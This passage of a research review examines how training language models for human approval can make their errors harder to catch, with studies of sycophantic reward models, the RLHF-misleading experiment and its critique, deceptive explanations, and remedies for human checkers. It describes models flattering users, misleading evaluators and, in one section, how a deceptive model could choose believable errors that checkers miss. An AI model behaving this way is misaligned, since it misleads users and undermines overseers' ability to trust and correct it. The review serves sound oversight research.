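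The preference model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, showed a similar weakness. It rated the false answer higher than a correction with an explanation 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions, and higher than a correction without one 95% of the time across all misconceptions. A correction without an explanation may therefore score poorly in training even when it is true.

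Shapira and colleagues found similar weaknesses in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave higher average scores to agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and to correction on the rest. As the number of candidate answers grew, picking the highest-scoring one produced more agreement on the first group of questions and less on the second, as the theory predicts.

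The most recent evidence suggests that human raters only weakly prefer answers that agree with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences. An AI grader rated how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

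| Collection | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears when the user is right and agreeing is accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. However, they point out that a model could learn from many justified agreements that agreement is rewarded in general. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is also large, so the choice of raters and the instructions they receive matter a great deal.

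Shapira and colleagues take their results to support replacing human feedback with explicit rules or AI feedback. But AI judges can also reward inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with a judge whose instructions played these values down. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause this, so other instructions might not have the same effect.

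These studies mostly measure agreement with the user, but people can approve falsehoods for other reasons. A reader may accept a wrong date in a biography, for example, without having any prior belief about it. To test the selection argument more directly, researchers have to train a model for approval and see whether people then miss more of its errors.

### An experiment on people's judgements

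Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which appeared at ICLR, a leading AI conference, in 2025.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

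For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available. They meant this to imitate the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

The table shows the miss rate, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

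| Task and reward | Before training | After training | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Training raised the evaluators' overall approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but made the models hardly any more accurate. Lack of effort doesn't explain the higher approval, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task with both the original and the trained model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

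Their comments fit the selection argument. The original reading model sometimes defended one answer and ended up arguing for the other, which exposed its mistakes, while the trained model was more consistent. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test. Training had rewarded passing simple tests, so we would expect the surviving errors to be ones that pass such tests.

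Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. These models did become more accurate, and the miss rate rose much less than after training on the flawed rewards. This supports the idea that verification removes most of the advantage of a convincing error.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reading experiment had serious flaws. They went through the code and found that the reward model scored an answer and an argument without access to the story. It could therefore reward plausible arguments but had no good way to favor correct ones.

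The model in training had a similar problem. It saw only the opening of each story, and Chandna and colleagues estimate that in about 88% of cases the opening lacked the information needed to answer the question. Since the model usually couldn't find the right answer, it could improve its score only by arguing more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to a newer model that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. In the original setup, the reward had risen while accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. After the changes, accuracy rose to about 70% along with the reward.

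It isn't clear that the missing story caused the original result, however. Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the change of model or instructions must have made some difference too. The researchers take this as a sign that the original finding is fragile.

They did not repeat the human study, so their results don't show how approval training affects people's miss rate. The results do show that this training can make a model more accurate when it has the necessary information. But a model that answers 70% of questions correctly could still make its remaining errors harder to catch, as in the invented example above, where accuracy rose and the catch rate fell.

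Chandna and colleagues published their critique with a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because real raters with little time can't check a long text either. They add that cutting texts short is common in popular training software, and that they never told the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so. They accept that people can disagree about where unintended deception begins.

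The comparison with busy raters is only partly convincing. A person with three minutes can search the story for a name or a quotation, as the evaluators in the study could, but the reward model had nothing to search. Chandna and colleagues also object that the original paper doesn't mention these restrictions, which readers need to know to judge how realistic the training was.

The programming result is more reliable. The software also cut off about a third of the task descriptions there, and it limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect, but they did not re-run that task. The increase of 18 percentage points is still a rough figure because it comes from only ten evaluators and one small model.

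There is still evidence that training for approval can make real people accept wrong answers more often. This happened when the reward didn't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so we can't infer much from the size of the increase about models whose developers use better rewards.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in production systems that learned from users' feedback, which they distinguish from hired annotators' ratings. Users may well be more lenient than annotators. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use them again.

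### Errors chosen to be believed

A model trained for approval needs no aim beyond earning reward to produce errors that pass checking. A deliberately deceptive model would instead know that a claim is false and make it because it expected the checker to believe it. It would favour errors that people miss anyway, such as a close substitute for the right name or a real source that doesn't support the claim.

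Its errors would therefore not be a random sample of the mistakes it could make. In the earlier example, a model that made both kinds of error equally often got 45% of them past the checkers. If it made only plausible errors, it would get 70% past them without any further training. A catch rate measured on accidental errors would overstate the share of this model's errors that checkers would catch.

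A deceptive model's errors wouldn't necessarily be the hardest to catch, because its falsehoods have to serve a purpose. To make a drug look safer than it is, the model would have to misstate something about that drug, and the checker may know the drug well. To choose errors the checker would miss, the model would also need a good idea of what the checker knows.

A checker can't tell from a plausible error whether the model meant it, because approval training and deliberate choice both lead to errors that people tend to believe, and ordinary mistakes can look the same. Deliberate errors would probably be concentrated in the claims that matter to the model's purpose, whereas accidental ones affect trivial claims too. If ten random claims in a report turn out to be true, that is some evidence that the model rarely makes mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it was honest about the one claim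 on which a decision depends.

Wen and colleagues found some evidence that training for approval and deliberate deception also differ in their effects inside the model. They tested a probe, a small program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probe almost perfectly recognised flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on incorrect programs from their own approval-trained model. A tool that detects deliberate deception may therefore miss errors that training for approval has made convincing.

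Models can also misstate the evidence for their answers. In the reading task, both the original and the trained model made up evidence, and evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. This doesn't prove that the model intended to deceive, because it had usually seen only the start of the story and may have had no way of knowing what the rest said.

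### How deceptive explanations change belief

Experimenters can study how deception affects belief by instructing a model to argue for the wrong verdict, so they don't need a model that deceives of its own accord. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues did this with news headlines and 589 Americans in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). Each person rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on each, and could then change the rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation.

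GPT-3, an old OpenAI model, wrote the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is FALSE because...". One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive healthcare, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported the headline by describing a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh. The researchers chose the best explanations from several attempts, so these were probably more convincing than GPT-3's average.

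A wrong verdict misled people even without an explanation, but a deceptive explanation made the effect considerably larger. In the researchers' regression, the wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

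Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and it may exaggerate how persuasive deception is. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can go up by only one point if the AI agrees, but can go down by three if it disagrees. If most first ratings were on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations had more room to change them. The comparison between wrong verdicts with and without explanations doesn't have this problem.

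People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation didn't logically support its verdict, so some readers apparently notice when an argument is inconsistent. But this is one of the signs of error that approval training made rarer in the reading experiment, by making the model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

Neither reflective thinking nor self-rated knowledge reliably protected people from deceptive explanations. People who scored well on a test of resisting their first impulse were not significantly less affected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed the headline slightly more after a deceptive explanation. However, they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation itself may have made them feel well informed.

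The researchers themselves seem to have missed an error. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a preprint about the same project, lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true trivia statement and labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so the labels are the wrong way round. According to the preprint, each researcher had independently checked whether the explanations were true. The mistake doesn't affect the results above, which are for headlines.

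Deceptive arguments can also change people's opinions on questions with no simple right answer. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, showed 602 people AI-written arguments on social issues. Some of the arguments distorted evidence or misused experts' authority. Several kinds of deceptive argument were more persuasive when they opposed the reader's existing view. This may again be partly because readers who already agreed could not shift much further towards the argument's position. People who knew little about the topic were especially open to manipulated information.

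Yeo and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud while they read. Some distrusted details, such as a statistic, but found the overall story plausible and were persuaded anyway. Forming an opinion is different from judging whether a claim is true, and ten people is a small group. But if checkers behave similarly, they could mark a number in an AI report as doubtful and still accept the conclusion that depends on it.

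## Changing how the checker reads

A checker can try several remedies alone by reading differently. Most come from research on the illusory truth effect, which concerns claims people have seen before. Good results in that research suggest the remedies may help with claims that recur in a long report or return in a second draft. They don't show that a reader will catch more errors the first time they see a claim, which only a few of the experiments below measured.

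### Judging each claim at first reading

The simplest remedy is for the checker to judge whether each claim is true when first reading it, instead of reading to the end and forming a general impression. Experimenters test this by having some people rate the truth of every statement in the exposure phase, while others just read the statements or do an irrelevant task.

In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, repetition raised later belief by 0.47 standard deviations after passive reading and 0.42 after an irrelevant task. When people had judged truth at first reading, the effect was 0.10, and the margin of error included zero. These averages come from different studies that also varied in other ways, but adjusting for those differences did not shrink the gap.

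*An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) made the comparison within single experiments and found an important limit. The experiments used false statements such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard" (it is the cheetah), and randomly assigned people to rate either truth or interest first. In the last two experiments, with 68 and 89 students, a multiple-choice test at the end showed which facts each student knew. The table gives the repetition effect, which is how much higher the students rated repeated falsehoods than new ones on a six-point scale.

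| | Rated interest first | Rated truth first |
|---|---|---|
| Fact known, tested at once | +0.29 | −0.12 |
| Fact known, tested two days later | +0.20 | −0.09 |
| Fact not known, tested at once | +0.14 | +0.15 |
| Fact not known, tested two days later | +0.14 | +0.17 |

Judging truth first removed the effect when students knew the relevant fact but made no difference when they didn't. Brashier and colleagues conclude that the task prompts people to search their memory, which helps only if they already know the fact. If so, the task remedies only knowledge neglect, the failure to use what one knows.

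Other evidence suggests that the limit is less strict. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) tested claims about products from invented brands, so nobody could have had prior knowledge of them. Repetition made the claims seem truer to people who had only read them, but not to people in a second experiment who had first judged whether they were true. Most of the studies behind Ye and colleagues' average also used trivia that few people know. Perhaps people who have rated a claim remember their rating and repeat it, whether or not they know the fact. That would keep belief from rising, but it would also preserve a wrong first rating.

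Calvillo and Smelter (2020) report in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* that the remedy also works for news headlines. They had noticed that repetition mattered more in a study where people first rated how funny the headlines were than in one where people first said whether they would share them. They suspected that deciding whether to share a headline already makes people think a little about whether it is true.

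In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) studied the most relevant participants, professional moderators who review posts for technology companies. They recruited moderators in India and the Philippines and showed them headlines about COVID-19. In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting some headlines were, then judged the accuracy of those headlines and some new ones. They called 48.5% of the repeated headlines true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. In a later experiment with 239 moderators, when they rated accuracy at first reading, repetition no longer made them more likely to call false headlines true. The estimate was imprecise, but Lin and colleagues found similar results among about 1,000 Indians and 1,200 Filipinos from the general public.

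The moderators who were susceptible to repetition had been told to rate how interesting the content was, which is not their job. People who judge accuracy for a living may therefore already have some of this protection at work. But a reviewer who reads AI output mainly for tone, formatting or length is doing a task closer to rating interest, and might benefit from a separate pass for accuracy.

It is unclear how long the protection lasts. Ye and colleagues, citing earlier research, say it fades after about two days. Brashier and colleagues found that it still held after two days for facts people knew, but did not test a longer delay. A checker who returns to a report the following week should probably judge its claims again.

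Judging truth takes only a little extra time. In Brashier and colleagues' first experiment, people took 5.6 seconds to rate a statement's truth and 4.1 seconds to rate how interesting it was. That difference would add about 25 minutes over 1,000 claims, though real claims are longer than trivia.

The rate of false alarms, where a checker doubts a true statement, is harder to estimate because Brashier and colleagues analysed only the false statements. In the third experiment, students who had practised judging truth also gave lower truth ratings to new falsehoods (3.20, compared with 3.35). Most of this gap came from falsehoods that contradicted something they knew, so they may have been using their knowledge better rather than doubting everything. To confirm that, we would need their ratings of true statements.

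A checker who judges every sentence can still miss wrong words. In the Moses experiments, people often missed errors even when their only task was to look for them.

### General warnings

Warning people that some of what they are about to read is false, without saying which parts, takes less effort than giving a verdict on each claim. Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from such warnings. The repetition effect was 0.34 in studies that gave a warning before the first reading and 0.44 in studies that didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The difference was even smaller for warnings given just before the final test (0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without).

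In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) found in three experiments that a warning had a large benefit, provided it came before the first reading. People read 36 obscure trivia claims for five seconds each and later judged whether these and 36 new ones were true. They did so three to six days later in the first experiment and about 20 minutes later in the others. The table shows the share of claims people judged true.

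| | New claims | Repeated claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (220 students)** | | |
| No warning | 51% | 70% |
| Warning before first reading | 51% | 60% |
| **Experiment 2 (282 online workers)** | | |
| No warning | 48% | 78% |
| Warning before the test only | 46% | 80% |
| Warning before first reading and test | 53% | 65% |
| **Experiment 3 (404 online workers)** | | |
| Warning before the test only | 49% | 76% |
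| Warning before first reading and test | 50% | 61% |

Across the three experiments, the repetition effect was 0.68 standard deviations with an early warning and 1.42 without a warning. Warning people that "some" claims were false worked as well as warning them that half were.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In many studies of the effect, people judge truth during the first reading, and Ye and colleagues point out that a warning then adds little. Ye and colleagues also compared different studies, while Jalbert and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive a warning or not. For someone who would otherwise read passively, the Jalbert experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that an early warning helps for at least several days.

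However, the warning did not make people better at telling true claims from false ones. It reduced the undeserved boost in belief that repetition gave to both. In the earlier example, an average repetition effect cut Ana's catch rate to about 45% and her false alarm rate to about 5%. A warning that halved the effect would raise them to about 53% and 7%, so she would catch more errors but also reject more true claims.

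Jalbert and colleagues suggest that a warning makes people think of alternatives while they read. Someone who expects falsehoods and reads that cycling is the first event in a triathlon may wonder whether it is running or swimming. The alternative then comes to mind when the claim appears again. This would explain why a warning at the test comes too late. More detailed advice may still help at that stage. Jalbert and colleagues cite Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017), who found that a full explanation of the illusory truth effect, with instructions for resisting it, reduced the effect, while a general warning did not.

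In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, some participants saw a warning that the chatbot answers they were judging might be inaccurate. They were better at detecting fabrications than people who saw no warning, and did not rate genuine answers significantly lower. This result is more encouraging than the one for trivia, because people were reading the claims for the first time and the warning did not clearly increase false alarms.

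The people in these experiments read a warning once and then started the task. Many chatbots display a permanent warning that they can make mistakes, which regular users may no longer notice. Managers might do better to put a reminder at the start of each review.

### Marking a claim as false

Someone who finds an error can tell other readers that the particular claim is false, which can reverse the effect of repetition. In the studies where people received some sign during the first phase that a claim was false, Ye and colleagues found an average effect of −0.18, meaning that people later found the repeated claims less believable than new ones. The result depended heavily on the kind of sign.

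| How people learned that a claim was false | Repetition effect | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after the first phase | −1.12 | 7 |
| Feedback immediately after the claim | −0.91 | 2 |
| An unreliable source, such as a speaker who always says false things | −0.73 | 16 |
| A qualifier, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| A label, such as "disputed by a third-party fact-checker" | +0.04 | 5 |

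Ye and colleagues urge caution because each figure rests on so few measurements. The margin of error for labels runs from −0.29 to +0.38, so labels could do modest good or modest harm. Their wording may also matter. In one study that Ye and colleagues mention, a "disputed" label had little effect, but a plain "false" label eliminated the illusion. A reviewer who finds an error in a shared draft should therefore probably say that the claim is false and give the correct fact, instead of marking it as questionable.

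The averages pool studies with different delays, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts. How long source cues help may depend on whether people remember where a claim came from, and Brashier and colleagues note that people are bad at remembering sources.

An experiment by Bell and colleagues with 527 people gives some reason to doubt that labelling a text as AI-generated would make readers discount it. The researchers labelled some product claims as advertising, in white letters on bright red, and others as the results of scientific studies. When people judged the claims a few minutes later without the labels, they did not rate the advertising claims significantly lower than the rest. Making advertisements 60% of the list instead of 20% made no difference either.

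This result is consistent with the strong effect of source cues in the table. For one of those cues, people were told that everything a certain speaker said was false, whereas an advertisement can easily be accurate. A chatbot is more like the advertisement. Most of its claims may be true, so the label "written by AI" gives the reader little reason to doubt any particular sentence.

Marking some errors can also make readers trust everything else too much. Brashier and colleagues cite Pennycook and others (2019), who found that tagging some fake news stories as false made untagged stories seem more accurate. If a reviewer or a software tool flags three sentences in an AI report, a second reader may assume somebody has checked the rest. Signs that a claim is true carry a similar risk. Ye and colleagues found a repetition effect of 0.70 for claims that came with such a sign, compared with 0.43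 for claims without one, though this difference disappeared in one of their sensitivity analyses.

### Turning claims into questions

A checker could also turn each statement into a question, such as "Are the largest lithium deposits in the world located in Bolivia?" Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *“Questioning” the truth effect*, tested this with trivia most people don't know. People saw 20 sentences for a few seconds each and then judged the truth of these and 20 new ones.

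| | Repetition effect for statements | Repetition effect for questions |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (100 people) | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Experiment 2 (325 people) | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| Experiment 3 (235 people) | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The figures are standardised differences (Cohen's d). In the first two experiments, each person saw either only statements or only questions at first reading, while in the third everyone saw a mixture. The effect for questions was not statistically significant in the first experiment but was in the two larger ones, so questions weaken the effect of repetition without removing it.

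In the second experiment, some people first read claims as questions and later rated them as ordinary statements. They benefited about as much as people who saw questions both times. So the remedy works by changing how people take in a claim, not because questions are awkward to rate. It also worked for facts people probably didn't know, so it doesn't depend on recalling the right answer. Mattavelli and colleagues suggest that a question makes people less certain and leads them to imagine other answers. In the third experiment, repetition did increase certainty less for questions than for statements, but this is only a correlation.

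People judged the sentences straight after reading them, so we don't know how long the benefit lasts. Mattavelli and colleagues did not report the effect of questions on true and false sentences separately, so we also don't know how often questions make people doubt true ones. In the first two experiments, people found new sentences about equally believable as questions or as statements, which suggests that questions did not make them more sceptical in general. In the third, they found new questions slightly less believable than new statements.

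An earlier study by Calvillo and Harris (2023) found that repetition had no effect on headlines that people had first read as questions. But the study compared old headlines in question form with new ones in statement form, so either the repetition or the change of form could explain the result.

Checkers who use questions should phrase them carefully. The Moses question takes the false part for granted, whereas Mattavelli and colleagues' questions ask whether the whole claim is true. So for the false claim about Marie Curie, "Was her second Nobel Prize in medicine?" should be a better question than "When did she win the Nobel Prize in medicine?" The experiments on emphasis support this prediction, but it needs a direct test.

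### Making the text harder to read

If easy reading makes errors harder to notice, a hard-to-read typeface might help people catch them. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, tested this in two experiments with the Moses illusion, printing the questions in type that was either easy or difficult to read. People caught more errors when the type was difficult to read.

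However, they also gave fewer correct answers to a question that contained no error. Song and Schwarz explain both results by saying that people are less willing to go with the first answer that comes to mind when the type is hard to read. That answer is wrong for a distorted question but usually right for a sound one. The difficult type therefore made people more hesitant, but it isn't clear that it made them better at telling the two kinds of question apart. A checker who became more hesitant about AI output would reject or look up more true claims.

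Later research casts doubt on the broader idea that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully. In a famous experiment, people solved more trick maths problems when the problems appeared in a faint, hard-to-read font. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer et al., 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on the number of correct solutions. It also found no benefit when it looked separately at people of different abilities and at different settings. The hard-to-read fonts did make people slightly slower.

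Meyer and colleagues did not directly refute Song and Schwarz, because solving a maths problem is different from noticing a wrong name. But they left much less reason to expect the finding to apply generally. Changing the print may be a poor way to improve checking in any case. Jalbert and colleagues point out that repetition often affects belief more than clear print does, and that telling people to be accurate works better against the effect of print than against the effect of repetition. Because the evidence for a benefit is weak and there is some evidence of a drawback, there is little reason to make AI text harder to read.

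### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A checker could also form an answer before looking at the AI's. This should keep the AI's answer from becoming the starting point for the checker's thinking. Researchers call such methods cognitive forcing because they force people to think before they can accept a suggestion.

In an early experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with ordinary AI advice and explanations. In one design, people made their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. Taken together, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so users might avoid such a tool if they had the choice.

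Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found no such benefit among doctors. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The others listened, answered and rated their confidence before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer.

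The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its recommendations to make them steadily less accurate. The recommendations were correct for 90% of the recordings in the first block of ten, then 60%, 50% and finally none. In the last block, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the sound itself, a further clue that something was wrong.

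The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and answering before seeing the AI's recommendation made no reliable difference overall. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so the share of correct final answers there is also the catch rate. It was 52% for doctors who answered first and 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, and it doesn't suggest a large benefit.

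The doctors who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation gave first answers that were about as accurate in the last block as at the beginning. Their accuracy fell only after they saw the recommendation, so some of them must have abandoned a correct answer. Their confidence in their own first answers also fell over the experiment, faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy led them to question themselves rather than the AI. When asked afterwards what they had noticed, only six of the 48 doctors mentioned that the AI had become less reliable.

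The first block gives a rough idea of the false alarm rate. The AI was right about nine of the ten recordings, so doctors who always accepted its advice would have scored 90%. They scored 81%, which means they wrongly rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the single error. These figures combine both groups, so they don't show whether answering first raised the rate.

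The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Buçinca and colleagues' comparison groups saw explanations, which can make wrong advice more persuasive, while Schlicker and colleagues' doctors saw only a verdict of normal or abnormal. The doctors' AI also started well and then deteriorated quickly, in a fixed order. A real fault might be subtler or come and go, and a doctor in a clinic would know more about the patient. Still, the result is a serious problem for any procedure that relies on people answering first, because they can form a correct judgement and then abandon it.

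An organisation might prevent this by requiring a source or a second opinion whenever the checker's first answer differs from the AI's, instead of letting the checker choose again after seeing the AI's answer. The doctors' first answers would then have been useful even when the doctors stopped trusting them. Schlicker and colleagues did not test such a rule, and it would add work every time a checker's first answer was wrong.

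A checker can't write down an answer to every claim in a long text before reading it, but could do so for the few facts that matter most, such as the dose in a medical summary or the deadline in a contract. The checker can then put these answers side by side with the text, which makes differences much easier to see. Studying the subject beforehand doesn't allow this comparison, and it hardly helped people spot errors in the Moses experiments.

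### Matching remedies to failures

The table lists the remedies by the failure they are meant to address. "Tested on AI output" includes advice that researchers edited to contain errors.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost in false alarms | Tested on AI output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging each claim at first reading | Belief from repetition, and neglect of known facts | Not clearly measured | No |
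| A warning before reading | Belief from repetition, and failure to suspect an error | Less belief in repeated true claims, but no significant cost for genuine chatbot answers | Yes, with some benefit |
| Feedback that a claim is false | Continued belief in an error somebody has already found | Depends on whether the feedback is right | No |
| Turning a claim into a question | Belief from repetition, even without knowledge of the fact | Uncertain | No |
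| Hard-to-read type | Failure to notice a wrong word | Fewer correct answers to sound questions | No |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Over-reliance on the AI's answer | Not separately measured in the heart-sound trial | Yes, with mixed results |

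## Checking with search results, AI assistants and AI debate

A checker who can't settle a claim from memory needs help from a search engine, an AI model that comments on the claim, or two models that argue about it. Such help can raise accuracy by exposing errors, but also merely by making people agree with the AI more often. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A person working alone gets 60 of those 80 right and 10 of the other 20, for a score of 70. If the AI's help leads this person to copy every answer, the score rises to 80, but all 20 of the AI's errors get through.

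To see whether help improves checking, we need to know how often people answer correctly when the AI is wrong. In a yes-or-no task, a correct answer then means the person caught the AI's error. With more options, a correct answer takes more than catching the error, because someone can reject the AI's answer and still pick another wrong one.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of showing people the work of an AI fact-checker, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. The fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as final. They measured the AI's confidence as the share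 of valid runs that agreed with this verdict.

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd workers and 80.6% for a majority vote among several workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore let the AI decide the other sentences and looked for the help that would most improve people's judgement of these 280.

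Each group of raters saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output and was warned that it could be misleading. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences, or how their accuracy compared with that of unaided raters.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No reliable change | No reliable change |
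| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, not a reliable change |
| Verdict only | Higher | Lower, but not reliably |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two opposing outputs, one for each verdict | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The fullest displays improved raters' accuracy most when the AI was right and reduced it most when the AI was wrong, so raters who saw them were not reliably more accurate overall than unaided ones. Only the search results with quotations reliably improved overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, so a reader can draw a better one. But the quotations did not clearly raise the catch rate. They helped raters with the sentences the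 AI had judged correctly, without making them more likely to share its mistakes.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer helped, and the display with the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than they were unaided. Perhaps deferring to the AI now hurt them because their own judgement had improved.

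When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority of unaided raters decided the rest, accuracy was 89.3%. It was 91.3% when the raters saw the quotations. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the raters with quotations took part later, and practised but unaided raters reached 90.3%.

This division of labour can let convincing errors through, because no person checks the sentences about which the AI is fairly confident. The published figures imply that the AI misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and that it was fairly confident about roughly 125 of these. Those 125 make up about three quarters of the errors that remained in the best version of the combined system.

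### More agreement and fewer corrections

A much broader comparison found that help from an AI can sharply lower the catch rate while hardly changing overall accuracy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 crowd workers made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. They judged, among other things, whether statements about different cultures were true, which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and whether an AI's message was deceptive. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so the accuracies are lower than they would be on everyday questions.

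Three people answered each question without help, and three answered it with each of two kinds of help. The most common answer in each set of three answers counted as the human answer.

The first kind of help was a list of up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The researchers hoped seeing alternatives would help people recognise a wrong answer. They shuffled the list and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from automatically taking its top answer. For the second kind, Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the rest for them to answer.

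In the table, the figures marked "about" follow from the published ones.

| Questions | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| **List of answers from Sonnet** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Those Sonnet got right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| **Smaller questions from Gemini** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those Gemini got right | about 78% | about 89% |
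| Those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, people got about 290 more questions right among those the model had answered correctly, and about 210 fewer among those it had got wrong. Overall accuracy therefore rose modestly, but people corrected little more than a fifth of the model's errors with help, compared with well over a third without it.

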